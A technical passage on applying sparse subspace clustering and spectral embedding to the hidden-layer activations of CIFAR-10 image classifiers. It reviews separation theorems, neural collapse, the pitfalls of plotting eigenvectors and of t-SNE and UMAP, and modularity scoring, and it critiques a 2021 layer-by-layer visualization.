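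The other side of the condition is the incoherence, which is computed from one vector per image. This vector lies in the subspace of the image's class, and its inner product with every other image in the class is between −1 and 1. Among all such vectors, it has the largest inner product with the image itself (the shortest is used if several tie). The incoherence of a class is the largest absolute cosine between any of its images' vectors and any image from another class. If the incoherence is smaller than the inradius for every class, the graph joins only images of the same class.

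Under this condition, two subspaces can share some directions, so that their smallest principal angle is zero. In high dimensions, images spread evenly over their subspaces rarely lie close to the shared part. In simulations with ten random subspaces of a 50-dimensional space, the graph joined only points from the same subspace when each subspace had 7 to 10 dimensions. Even with 7 dimensions each, the total is 70, which exceeds 50, so the subspaces cannot be independent.

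### Noise

Real activation vectors lie near a subspace at best. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, analysed the version of SSC that accepts some error, the one Saini and colleagues use. Let each clean vector have length 1, let δ be the length of the largest disturbance, and suppose for simplicity that all classes have the same inradius ρ and incoherence ν. Then some value of τ gives every image at least one neighbour, and only neighbours from its own class, if

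$$\delta \le \frac{\rho(\rho - \nu)}{2 + 7\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, the limit is 2.7% of a vector's length. At 1% noise, the theorem covers every τ from 2.1 to 11.1, including the τ = 10 used in the 2021 study. At 2% noise, the range ends at 5.1.

This bound allows for disturbances in the worst possible directions. Random noise does much less harm because, in a wide layer, it is nearly orthogonal to everything else. Wang and Xu showed that SSC can tolerate random noise with a larger norm than the signal.

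Spectral clustering doesn't need a graph that joins only images of the same class, because weak edges between classes do little damage. Such a graph also doesn't guarantee correct clusters, since the images of one class may not all be connected.

### When one class splits

A graph can avoid joining images of different classes without connecting all the images of each class. A graph with no edges does this, and *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Wang, Wang and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a graph that joins the images of each class in separate pairs. SSC can't produce a graph with no edges when it has to reconstruct each image exactly, but it can still split a class into disconnected groups.

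Nasihatkon and Hartley showed in 2011 that whether a class can split into several components depends on the dimension of its subspace, as *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) describes. In two or three dimensions, a class always forms one component if its images are in general position, meaning that no r of them are linearly dependent in an r-dimensional subspace. In four or more dimensions, a class can split even under this condition.

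*Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs* (2018) gives an example with two four-dimensional subspaces, each containing 160 points placed around two orthogonal circles. The optimal reconstruction of a point uses nearby points on the same circle, so no edge connects one circle to the other, and the graph has four components instead of two. Using 50 of the 320 points as shared anchors for all the reconstructions reduced the number of components to two.

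Weak connections can cause almost the same problem, even in a plane. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* gives an example where the points of one subspace form two groups separated by a gap. The few edges across the gap have such small weights that spectral clustering may treat the groups as separate clusters.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Elhamifar and Vidal report that points of one subspace always formed a single component in their extensive experiments. They still describe an extra penalty that favours reusing the same few neighbours for many points, which keeps a class connected.

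If the cars in some layer form two components, the network may represent front views and side views differently, or SSC may have split a single subspace. Wang and colleagues' method for repairing split classes offers a way to check. It fits a subspace to each component and merges components whose subspaces coincide. They proved that this recovers the exact classes if the data are noise-free and in general position and every edge joins points of the same class. For noisy data, the method merges the closest subspaces until the expected number remains, which requires knowing that number and the dimension of the subspaces. The split between the cars would be an artefact of SSC if both groups span the same subspace, and would reflect a difference in the activations if they span clearly different ones.

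### Wide layers and narrow layers

The theorems assume that each class has more images than its subspace has dimensions, and that the images still span the subspace when any one is removed. Early layers often violate this assumption. In the small classifier's first layer, for example, 10,000 activation vectors are usually linearly independent. When all the vectors are independent, any division of the images into groups, even a random one, produces groups that span independent subspaces, so this independence is not evidence that the layer separates the classes. The theorem about independent subspaces also does not apply, because no image's activation vector lies in the span of the others in its class. The graph then depends entirely on which approximate reconstructions SSC accepts.

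A narrow layer has the opposite problem. With 1,000 test images per class, small variations alone can make every CIFAR-10 class span all 512 dimensions of a 512-neuron layer, so all ten subspaces would be the same.

An analyst can instead look for a subspace that holds most of the squared length of each class's activations. Wang and Xu suggest treating, for example, 90% of the squared length as signal and the rest as noise, and their theorem applies if any such division meets its conditions. But noise with 10% of the squared length has about 32% of the length, far more than the 2.7% in the example above. The looser bound for random noise does not help much either, because what a network computes about an image beyond the first few components is unlikely to be random.

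### A shared direction and an offset

ReLU outputs are never negative, so no two activation vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. If the weighted sums in a wide layer are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the vectors for two unrelated images have a cosine similarity of about zero before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the average output is 0.40 and the average squared output is 0.5. The positive average gives all the vectors a common component, which raises the cosine similarity to 0.40²/0.5, or about 0.32.

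The common component shrinks the angles between class subspaces. In the same example, the average of 100 cat vectors lies in the cat subspace and is only about 12 degrees from the average of 100 truck vectors, which lies in the truck subspace, although the two classes have nothing else in common. The sufficient condition on principal angles therefore fails. SSC may still succeed, because the common component makes up only about a third of each vector's squared length and leaves the images well spread. In a real layer, the component could be larger. Soltanolkotabi and Candès show how SSC fails when nearly all images of a class bunch around one line. Representing an image that departs from the line then takes very large coefficients on other images of its class, so SSC selects images from other classes that allow smaller coefficients.

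Affine SSC, the variant in which each image's coefficients add up to 1, handles shared offsets better than ordinary SSC. Subtracting the same vector from every image's activations does not change the graph, because the subtracted parts cancel. Li, You and Vidal (2018), in *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering*, show that affine SSC is equivalent to appending a 1 to every data vector and running ordinary SSC. An affine subspace of dimension r, which need not pass through the origin, then becomes part of a linear subspace of dimension r + 1. If these larger subspaces are independent, the graph joins only images of the same class.

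The constraint also changes how many neighbours an image gets. If an image lies inside the region enclosed by other images of its class, some combination of those images with no negative coefficients reproduces it. Because the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, their ℓ₁ norm is 1, the lowest value the constraint allows. All such combinations tie, and some spread the weight over many images of the class. Li and colleagues use these dense solutions to prove that affine SSC can keep a class connected. The drawback is that if other classes overlap the region, combinations that include their images tie as well.

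Li and colleagues found that affine SSC performed better than linear SSC on several real data sets. It also seems the more natural choice for activations after a ReLU.

### Networks that preserve the structure of their input

A hidden layer's subspace structure may also come from the images. Rupashree, Baskar and Pimentel-Alarcón prove in *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* that some networks preserve such structure.

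The structure of N images can be represented by an N-by-N matrix P, which projects onto the space spanned by the rows of a data matrix with one image per column. If the images come from independent subspaces and the data are free of noise, the entry of P for two images can be nonzero only if they belong to the same subspace. Low-rank self-expression returns this same P for such data. A layer preserves the structure if its outputs have nearly the same P as its inputs.

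Multiplying clean data by the layer's weights, here called A, leaves P unchanged, as long as A does not merge any directions that the data use. All the damage comes from noise and from the ReLU. If X is the noisy input, E the noise, Y the output and R the sum of the subspaces' dimensions, the condition in *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* is

$$g > \frac{\sqrt{27R}}{\varepsilon} \max\big(\|E\|,\; \|AE\|,\; \|Y - AX\|\big).$$

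Here g is a spectral gap, which measures how clearly the R main directions stand out from the rest, and ε limits how far any entry of P may move. The last term measures what the ReLU removes and is zero if no weighted sum is negative. For several layers, the permitted change is divided among them.

The experiments used four subspaces of four dimensions each, with 100 points per subspace in a 400-dimensional space. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, with one hidden layer of 80 ReLU neurons. Random initial weights destroyed the structure, but during training the condition held more and more often and the change in P shrank, although the training objective did not reward this. A five-layer ReLU network behaved the same way. When the initial weights were all positive, the structure was preserved from the start, because positive weights and positive data give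 the ReLU only positive inputs, which it leaves unchanged.

In the experiment, a three-layer convolutional network and a four-layer transformer did not preserve the structure of their input, though both still grouped the data accurately. The convolutional result matters here because VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are all convolutional. A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix, so in principle the theorem could cover a plain convolutional layer whose ReLU removes little, but the experiment suggests that trained networks don't continue to meet that condition.

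Preservation also cannot explain how mixed classes become separated. A layer that satisfies the condition acts almost like a linear map, and it keeps mixed classes mixed just as it keeps separate classes separate. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) contains a related proof that very wide linear networks preserve the geometry of their data, while nonlinear functions such as the ReLU can change it. If classes become separated between two layers, the nonlinear part must have contributed.

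### Structure already in the pixels

How much subspace structure the activations can inherit depends on the images. Soltanolkotabi and Candès cite work in which 12-dimensional subspaces approximate the transformations of a handwritten digit well. By contrast, *Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023) states that in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, images of the same digit do not lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and that subspace clustering fails on the raw images. The two may disagree because slightly rotated or thickened copies of one person's 7 vary far less than sevens written by many people.

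The case for inheritance is weaker for photographs. *Geometric Analysis of Nonlinear Manifold Clustering* describes CIFAR and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, as poorly suited to low-dimensional subspaces, and models each cluster as a curved surface instead. If a hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network does contain class subspaces, the network probably created them. *Robust Self-Supervised Convolutional Neural Network for Subspace Clustering and Classification* (2020) cites evidence that convolutional networks can learn such features, but this doesn't establish whether ordinary classification training produces them.

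However, edges between images of the same class can have a simpler origin. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, note that images with similar appearances or meanings tend to lie close together in a network's representations, whatever their labels. Two photographs of white ships on blue water may share an edge because of the water. One control is to build the graph from raw pixels and from the same network with random weights, using the same images and vectors of equal length. Only the excess of same-class edges over both controls can count as an effect of training.

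### Neural collapse

Near the output, activation vectors can depend mostly on the image's class. When training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the images' activation vectors in the last hidden layer tend towards a simple arrangement called neural collapse. The vectors of each class contract towards their average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart, so with ten classes the cosine between any two is −1/9. The weights of the output layer align with these averages, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

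Theoretical explanations of collapse mostly rely on a simplified model in which the last hidden layer's vectors can take any values, regardless of the images. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* points out that collapse in this model should depend only on the labels, and that experiments with randomly assigned labels support this. A network can evidently give similar vectors to images that have nothing in common except their label.

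The collapse is not complete, though. The same paper describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into five. The last layer's vectors still formed finer clusters within the merged classes, although the training labels did not distinguish them. Neural collapse is therefore best understood as a limit that training approaches, with small but meaningful differences remaining inside each class. It also describes training images, whereas Saini and colleagues built their graph from 10,000 test images. The vectors of test images that a network misclassifies cannot all lie at their own class's average.

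For SSC, full collapse would be the easiest possible case. Every image has exact duplicates in its class, and one duplicate reproduces it at an ℓ₁ norm of 1. If the vectors have length 1, any combination of images that point in other directions costs more. The graph is clean, even though each class has shrunk to a point. K-means and a simple search for nearest neighbours would succeed just as well. SSC might even do worse, because an exact solver can pick one arbitrary duplicate for each image and leave the class in pieces. (The ADMM loop treats duplicates alike when it starts from zero, so it spreads the weight over all of them.)

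When the graph in a late layer joins only images of the same class, the classes may therefore be compact clusters or extended subspaces, in which images far apart still take part in the same linear relations. Three measurements would help distinguish these shapes.

| Measurement on one layer | Compact clusters | Extended subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within a class, relative to the distance between class averages | Small | Can be large |
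| K-means on the same vectors | Separates the classes | Can fail |
| SSC after subtracting each image's class average | Few edges between classmates beyond chance | Edges still join classmates |

The third is the most direct, since it removes the position of each class and keeps only its directions. With ten equally large classes, about 10% of the edges would join images of the same class by chance. The class averages should come from a separate set of images, because otherwise the remainders in each class add up to zero, which makes them linearly dependent even when they are pure noise.

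The merged classes of *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* show why one measurement isn't enough. Suppose a merged class consists of two tight, equally large clusters. After subtraction they lie at opposite points, v and −v, on a line through the origin. SSC discards signs, so it would link all these images to one another, and the class would look like a one-dimensional subspace. The class's small spread would reveal the mistake, and so would a histogram of positions along the line, which would have two narrow peaks and nothing between them.

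## Drawing the graph in two dimensions with eigenvectors

A graph over 10,000 images has nearly 50 million possible edges, too many to inspect one by one. Spectral embedding turns the graph into a scatterplot by using eigenvector entries as the images' coordinates. The result depends heavily on which matrix and how many eigenvectors the analyst picks. For ten classes, standard SSC uses ten eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian matrix. The plots that Saini and colleagues published in 2021 use two eigenvectors of the affinity matrix W. In such a plot, all the points of a class can fall at the origin even though the graph separates that class perfectly from the others.

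### The normalized Laplacian

The degree dᵢ of an image is the total weight of its edges. In the seven-image example, the degrees are about 4.12, 4.12 and 4.24 in class A, 2.5 for both images in class B and 2 for both in class C. The degree matrix D has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The symmetric normalized Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}.$$

The normalized Laplacian L has 1s on its diagonal, and its entry for two different images i and j is −wᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ). This is −2.5/2.5 = −1 for B1 and B2, and −2/2 = −1 for C1 and C2. The two classes therefore have the same entries in L, even though class B has the heavier edge in W. That edge is heavier only because class B's two activation vectors differ in length.

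An image with no edges has degree zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Avoiding this requires leaving out such images or raising τ until they gain an edge.

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives the identity that explains why L is useful. Take any vector f with one number per image, and let gᵢ = fᵢ/√dᵢ. Then

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{pairs } \{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2.$$

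No term in the sum is negative, so no eigenvalue of L is negative. If f is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, the sum is zero, so every term is zero. Then gᵢ has the same value at both ends of every edge, so it is constant across all images joined by a path of edges, which form a connected component. The constant can differ between components. If the graph has k components, we can choose k constants freely, so L has exactly k independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

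In the seven-image example, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 0, 1.49, 1.51, 2 and 2. The three zeros correspond to the three classes.

### The standard recipe

The version of spectral clustering in Elhamifar and Vidal's algorithm goes back to Ng, Jordan and Weiss. For k clusters, it has four steps.

1. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Put them side by side as the columns of a table, so that each image has a row of k numbers.
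3. Divide each row by its length.
4. Run k-means on the rows.

If the graph has one component per class, every image in a class has the same row after step 3, and rows from different classes are at right angles, so k-means is very unlikely to misgroup the images. Without step 3, images with higher degrees would lie farther from the origin, because the eigenvectors contain the factor √dᵢ.

Step 3 can magnify noise. An image with a very low degree has a row close to zero, and dividing the row by its length scales up any noise in it. For example, (0.001, 0.002) becomes (0.45, 0.89), as prominent as any other row. Von Luxburg prefers a variant of the Laplacian, D⁻¹L' with L' = D − W, whose eigenvectors lack the factor √dᵢ and don't need this step. But an image that barely connects to anything is arguably an outlier, as von Luxburg also notes, and its cluster may not matter much.

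### A class at the origin

Saini and colleagues used the two eigenvectors of W with the largest eigenvalues, and noted that one could use the normalized Laplacian instead. The two options give very different layouts of the seven images.

Since the example graph has no edges between classes, each eigenvalue of W comes from one class's block. The blocks' largest eigenvalues are 1 + √10 (about 4.16) for class A, 2.5 for class B and 2 for class C. The first eigenvector of W is therefore nonzero only on class A, and the second only on class B.

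| Images | Two leading eigenvectors of W | Standard recipe with three eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | (0.57, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A3 | (0.58, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B1, B2 | (0, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C1, C2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

(The three-dimensional positions are correct up to a rotation of the whole arrangement.)

Class C lands on the origin only because its eigenvalue is smaller, although it is just as separate as the other classes. If C1's vector were 2.5 times as long as C2's, the edge between them would weigh 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. Class C would then lie on the second axis and class B at the origin, even though no angle between activation vectors would have changed.

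The effect is worse with ten perfectly separated classes. Two classes could each get an axis while the other eight land on a single point, which a reader would naturally mistake for a mixture. Overlap in the drawing is therefore poor evidence that classes overlap in the graph.

One class can even occupy both axes. Suppose a class D consists of two pairs of images, with an edge of weight 5 within each pair and one edge of weight 0.1 between the pairs. Its two largest eigenvalues are 5.05 and 4.95, both above class A's 4.16. Adding class D to the example would put A, B and C all at the origin, and D would appear as two groups. Von Luxburg warns in the tutorial that some blocks can appear several times among the leading eigenvectors while others are missing, and says that using the eigenvectors of W for clustering "should be discouraged". This problem cannot arise with the Laplacian in the ideal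 case, because each component contributes one zero eigenvalue, whatever its edge weights.

### A few images with heavy edges

A few images can also dominate an axis of the drawing, because the largest eigenvalue of W is at least as large as the weight of its heaviest edge. Two parallel activation vectors that differ tenfold in length can produce an edge of weight 10.1, whereas a class of 1,000 images that each have a degree of 4 has a largest eigenvalue of only 4, however well connected it is.

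An eigenvector concentrated on a few images also distorts the plot's scale. Eigenvectors have length 1, so one split evenly between two images gives each a coordinate of about 0.71, while one spread evenly over 1,000 images gives each about 0.03. Fitting the two outliers in the plot squeezes all the other images into a small area around the origin.

This could easily happen in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues found small groups of images with extremely long activation vectors in large ResNets. The normalized Laplacian divides by the degrees, which removes most of the advantage. Elhamifar and Vidal's optional rescaling of the coefficients also helps, because spectral clustering gives priority to preserving the strongest edges. In the seven-image example, rescaling gives B and C the same leading eigenvalue, 2. The second axis of the picture is then an arbitrary mixture of their leading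 eigenvectors, which depends on the software's numerical details.

### When everything is connected

Real graphs have stray edges between classes, and these usually connect all or nearly all the images. The first eigenvector of W then has the same sign at all of these images. This eigenvector maximizes vᵀWv among vectors of length 1, and replacing its negative entries with their absolute values cannot lower this quantity, because W has no negative entries. The entries also cannot be zero, because each is proportional to the weighted sum of the entries of the image's neighbours. If one entry were zero, its neighbours' entries would be zero too, then their neighbours' entries, and so on through all the connected images.

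So the first axis measures how strongly an image is tied to other strongly tied images, rather than dividing the images into a positive and a negative group. The second eigenvector is orthogonal to the first, so it must have entries of both signs. In the earlier example of two cats and two trucks with a stray edge between them, the first eigenvector is roughly (1, 1.05, 1.05, 1), and only the second separates the cats from the trucks.

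The Laplacian has a similar uninformative first eigenvector, whose entries are √dᵢ. The second, the Fiedler vector, splits the images into two groups. *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) describes the common practice of putting images with positive entries in one group and those with negative entries in the other. To draw a connected graph in two dimensions, it makes sense to skip the first eigenvector and plot the second against the third.

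A random walk that steps from image to image, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight, gives some intuition for the division. In the long run, 0.1/2.1 of the steps taken from cat images, or about 5%, lead to truck images. The Fiedler vector approximates the split into two groups for which such crossings, counted in both directions, are rarest. The approximation has no general guarantee of quality. von Luxburg gives the example of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, where cutting two edges would give two equal halves, but the unnormalized version of the method cuts lengthwise through every remaining rung.

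Even when edges connect the classes, a drawing based on W can still leave one class near the origin. Suppose stray edges of weight 0.1 join A3 to B1 and B2 to C1. All the entries of W's first eigenvector are now positive, but those for class C are below 0.001. In the second eigenvector, class C's entries are about 0.07, compared with 0.7 for class B. The second and third eigenvectors of the Laplacian, in the variant without the factor √dᵢ, instead place the three classes at roughly (−1.2, −0.2), (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.8), which form a wide triangle.

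### Six layers of a ResNet-36

Saini and colleagues used a ResNet-36 that classified 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They built an affinity graph at layers 1, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 36 and plotted the images by the two leading eigenvectors of W. They report that as depth increases, images of the same or similar classes move closer together and different classes separate. They had also measured a rise in modularity, a score of how much edge weight falls within classes, with the same kind of graph, and they saw the plots as support for that result.

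The separation between classes in the deep layers' plots is good evidence that the graph separates them, because the eigenvectors are computed without labels and thousands of images would be unlikely to group by class otherwise. The overlap in the shallow layers' plots is much weaker evidence that the graph mixes the classes. Classes that overlap in the first two eigenvectors of layer 1 may separate in the third or the eighth, or a few heavy edges may determine one of the plotted axes. The plots therefore support only half of the claim that classes move apart with depth, which also requires the classes to be less separated in the shallow layers.

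Saini and colleagues also plotted only images that the network classified correctly, which would leave out about 600 if they used the 10,000 test images. A ResNet computes its prediction by averaging the output of the final convolutional layers and applying one linear layer. Keeping only correctly classified images therefore guarantees that flat borders separate the classes perfectly in the space where the network makes its decision. The same images are missing from all six pictures, but there is no such guarantee in layer 1, where they aren't necessarily the ones on the wrong side of a border.

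One of the paper's examples is an image of a cat that the network classified as a bird with 97% confidence. In the graph of the final convolutional layer, the image was most strongly connected to the bird class, then to airplanes, then to cats. Its eight strongest individual neighbours included five birds and one cat. If plotted in the last panel, it would probably be a cat-coloured point among the birds.

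Rauber and colleagues' t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network included the misclassified images, about 21% of the total. Most of them lay in the centre, where the classes overlapped most, so deleting them would have emptied much of that area.

The 2021 figure leaves out only about 6% of the images, so the selection can't explain the whole effect, but it does make the gaps in the last panels look cleaner than they were. Saini and colleagues don't specify whether they removed the misclassified images before or after building the graph. Removing them beforehand would delete edges as well as points, including many of the edges that bridge classes.

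Plotting every image and marking the errors would easily avoid the problem. Rauber and colleagues drew misclassified images as triangles. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018), Webb, Lei and colleagues shaded them darker and in some plots scaled each point by the network's confidence.

### Following a class from layer to layer

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue. Two panels can therefore be mirror images only because the software returned v for one and −v for the other, so the cluster of trucks may appear on opposite sides of the two panels.

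When eigenvalues are equal, the ambiguity is larger. Any rotation of the corresponding eigenvectors is an equally valid answer. Ten classes of 1,000 images each might well have similar eigenvalues, and then a small change in the graph can turn the axes a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise. If A is a symmetric matrix and H a change to it, the space spanned by a chosen set of eigenvectors turns by an angle whose sine is at most

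$$\frac{\|H\|}{\delta},$$

where δ is the gap between the chosen eigenvalues and the rest. In the seven-image example, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of W is 0.5. Lengthening C1 closed that gap and swapped a visible class for an invisible one.

Procrustes alignment is a standard way to make the drawings of two layers comparable. It rotates, reflects and, if necessary, rescales one drawing to best match the other. This corrects flipped signs and rotations within the plane, but it can't recover a class that has moved to the third eigenvector, which the drawing leaves out. It would be better to align the full ten-dimensional embeddings of the two layers first, then choose one two-dimensional projection for both.

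t-SNE pictures need a different remedy. Rauber and colleagues decided against drawing each layer separately and aligning the results, because small changes in the data can move whole clusters around. Starting each layer's picture from the finished picture of the previous layer didn't work well either. Later layers then had a head start and looked better for that reason alone. They settled on starting every layer from the same finished picture, that of the first layer. For handwritten digits, the clusters stayed mostly in place over four hidden layers and became tighter, and few images switched cluster.

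### Eigengaps and the other eight eigenvectors

The eigenvalues are useful even without a drawing. With the eigengap heuristic, we look for a number k such that the first k eigenvalues of the Laplacian are close to zero and the next one is much larger. In the seven-image example with stray edges, the first four eigenvalues are 0, 0.014, 0.056 and about 1.5, so the gap still comes after the third. Changing the signs of the eigenvectors or rotating them doesn't affect this gap.

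von Luxburg tested the heuristic on points drawn from four bell-shaped clusters on a line, linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was clear when the clusters were well apart and harder to see when they were wider. When they overlapped heavily, there was no gap, although a person looking at the histogram could not have counted four clusters either.

For a CIFAR-10 network, a gap that appears after the tenth eigenvalue as depth increases would be better evidence than a change in the scatterplots. It would not be conclusive, because the eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are but not whether the groups are the classes. A layer that separates the six animals from the four vehicles, and little else, would have a gap after the second eigenvalue. If SSC split one class into two components, the gap would move to after the eleventh. Elhamifar and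 Vidal point out that counting components gives the number of subspaces only when no edges connect points in different subspaces, and that otherwise the number must be chosen by other methods.

A connected graph of ten well-separated classes generally needs nine eigenvectors in addition to the uninformative first one. Plotting every pair of the nine takes 36 panels per layer, which is a lot but feasible. Measurement is simpler if the embedding stays in ten dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) lists one to ten dimensions as typical for Laplacian eigenmaps and two or three for t-SNE. Of the common visualization methods, Laplacian eigenmaps is the most similar to this embedding.

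### How t-SNE and UMAP differ

t-SNE and UMAP are the usual tools for pictures of hidden layers. They make room for many clusters in two dimensions by pushing unrelated points apart. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), they generally separate existing clusters well, whereas other methods can suffer from crowding, in which clusters that are distinct in the original space land on top of one another.

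t-SNE starts from the distances between activation vectors. For image i, it gives every other image j a share of attention

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

t-SNE sets the width σᵢ so that each image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50. It then averages the shares in both directions, places the images in the plane, and moves them step by step until their closeness matches the shares as well as possible. UMAP also starts from a graph of near neighbours and balances attraction against repulsion.

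In t-SNE, neighbours are points close in distance, while SSC's neighbours take part in a common linear relation, so two classes on crossing planes can be separate in W but mixed in t-SNE. An analyst could combine the approaches by dividing W by its total weight and using it in place of t-SNE's averaged shares. The repulsion in t-SNE would then spread out classes that the eigenvectors of W leave at the origin. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a proof by Cai and Ma that the early phase of t-SNE, in which attraction is artificially strong, is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering.

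Distances in a t-SNE picture lose most of their meaning. Webb and colleagues caution that neither the area of a cluster nor the distance between well-separated clusters generally means anything. Bergam and colleagues prove the stronger result that a t-SNE picture cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the picture stays exactly the same.

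Suppose squared distances are 1 within classes and 9 between them, so images of different classes are three times as far apart as images of the same class. Suppose we then give each image its own neuron, which responds only to that image, with an activation of √50. This adds 100 to every squared distance. The distances become 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of only 4%, but t-SNE draws the same picture. Something similar may happen in wide layers, where much of what the network computes about an image is specific to that image. Two layers can therefore produce equally crisp t-SNE pictures even if they differ greatly in how far apart the classes are.

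Adding the constant doesn't change the order of the neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would work equally well on both versions of the data. This fits Rauber and colleagues' view that clear visual separation implies an easy classification task, but unclear separation doesn't necessarily imply a hard one. Bergam and colleagues suggest that ignoring a constant could be an advantage, since it may filter out high-dimensional noise.

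They also found that t-SNE can be unstable. For 200 points at equal distances from one another, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different pictures. With 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point at the overall average destroyed the two clusters in the t-SNE picture. UMAP was also unstable for nearly equidistant points, but the single added point affected it less.

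t-SNE treats outliers very differently from the eigenvectors of W. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, one point's distance from the rest can't be much more than about three times the width of the rest, and in practice it rarely gets close to that limit. In data on 5,050 card users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while a plain linear projection kept most of them apart. An image with an enormous activation vector might therefore dominate an entire axis in the 2021 kind of plot but not stand out in t-SNE.

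UMAP's random starting point adds another source of variation. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compares repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs for each. On one dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On points from a single bell-shaped cloud, the runs agreed almost perfectly, even on dense and sparse regions that were only noise. Repeating the run is therefore not a sufficient check. The paper recommends adding a little noise to the data or leaving some of it out before each of many runs, then aligning the results and taking the median position of each point. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false structure without much harm to the rest. Eigenvectors have no random start, but they could be tested in the same way, by rebuilding the graph from random subsets of the images and seeing which groups persist.

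Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. Suppose neighbours in the graph must be closer than some distance r in the picture, and all other pairs at least r apart. In the plane, an image can then have at most five neighbours that are not linked to one another, because with a sixth, two of them would be at an angle of 60 degrees or less as seen from the image, and so closer than r to each other. An image that appears in the reconstructions of a hundred otherwise unconnected images therefore cannot be drawn correctly. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for the great majority of graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The same typically holds for random graphs with planted clusters, even pronounced ones. Graphs in which every group is fully connected are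 an exception and fit on a line, but SSC keeps its graphs sparse.

Layer-by-layer plots made with these tools show a similar pattern to the 2021 figure. Webb and colleagues trained a small VGG-like network to distinguish two types of white blood cell, which it did with 95% accuracy, and plotted every layer with UMAP using the same random seed. One group of cells was separate from the rest starting at the first convolutional layer, and the two types were well separated from the seventh layer onward. Crowding is less of a problem here because two classes are much easier to draw than ten.

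de Bodt and colleagues, 21 specialists in such methods, regard two-dimensional pictures as a way to find hypotheses, which then need a separate test. For a class that appears in several pieces, the test can be quite direct. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) compares the edges of UMAP's neighbour graph with the labels before looking at the drawing. In data on fibre tracts, one large class was in pieces because the graph had too few edges between its members. Another class was well connected in the graph, and a different class cut into it in one run of UMAP but not in a second run with the same settings.

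## Scoring the graph with class labels

Class labels make it possible to measure how closely the edges of W follow the classes, rather than judging separation by eye from a drawing. Saini and colleagues used two scores for this in 2021. Modularity is a single number for a whole layer, equal to the share of edge weight inside classes minus the share expected by chance. The affinity vote labels each image with the class to which its edges have the greatest total weight.

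### Modularity

Counting the edges between groups is a poor measure of structure, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, because putting every node in one group leaves no edges between groups at all. Modularity corrects for this by subtracting what random placement of the edges would produce:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

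Here dᵢ is the degree of image i, 2m is the sum of all degrees, cᵢ is the class of image i, and δ is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise.

The subtracted term is the weight expected between images i and j if every edge were cut in the middle and the loose ends rejoined at random. A loose end from image i joins one from image j with probability dⱼ/2m, so the expected weight between them is dᵢdⱼ/2m. In the seven-image example, where 2m is 21.49, the expected weight between A1 and A2 is 0.79 and the actual weight is 2. Between A1 and B1, the expected weight is 0.48 and the actual weight is zero.

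Adding up the terms class by class gives a simpler form. If e_g is the share of all edge weight that lies inside class g, and a_g is that class's share of the total degree, then

$$Q = \sum_g \left(e_g - a_g^2\right).$$

Every edge in the example joins two images of the same class, so e_g equals a_g. Class A has 58.1% of the degree, B 23.3% and C 18.6%, and

$$Q = 1 - (0.581^2 + 0.233^2 + 0.186^2) \approx 0.57.$$

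(Saini and colleagues define m as the number of edges. With weighted edges it has to be their total weight. Using the count, which is five here, would give 0.18.)

### The ceiling

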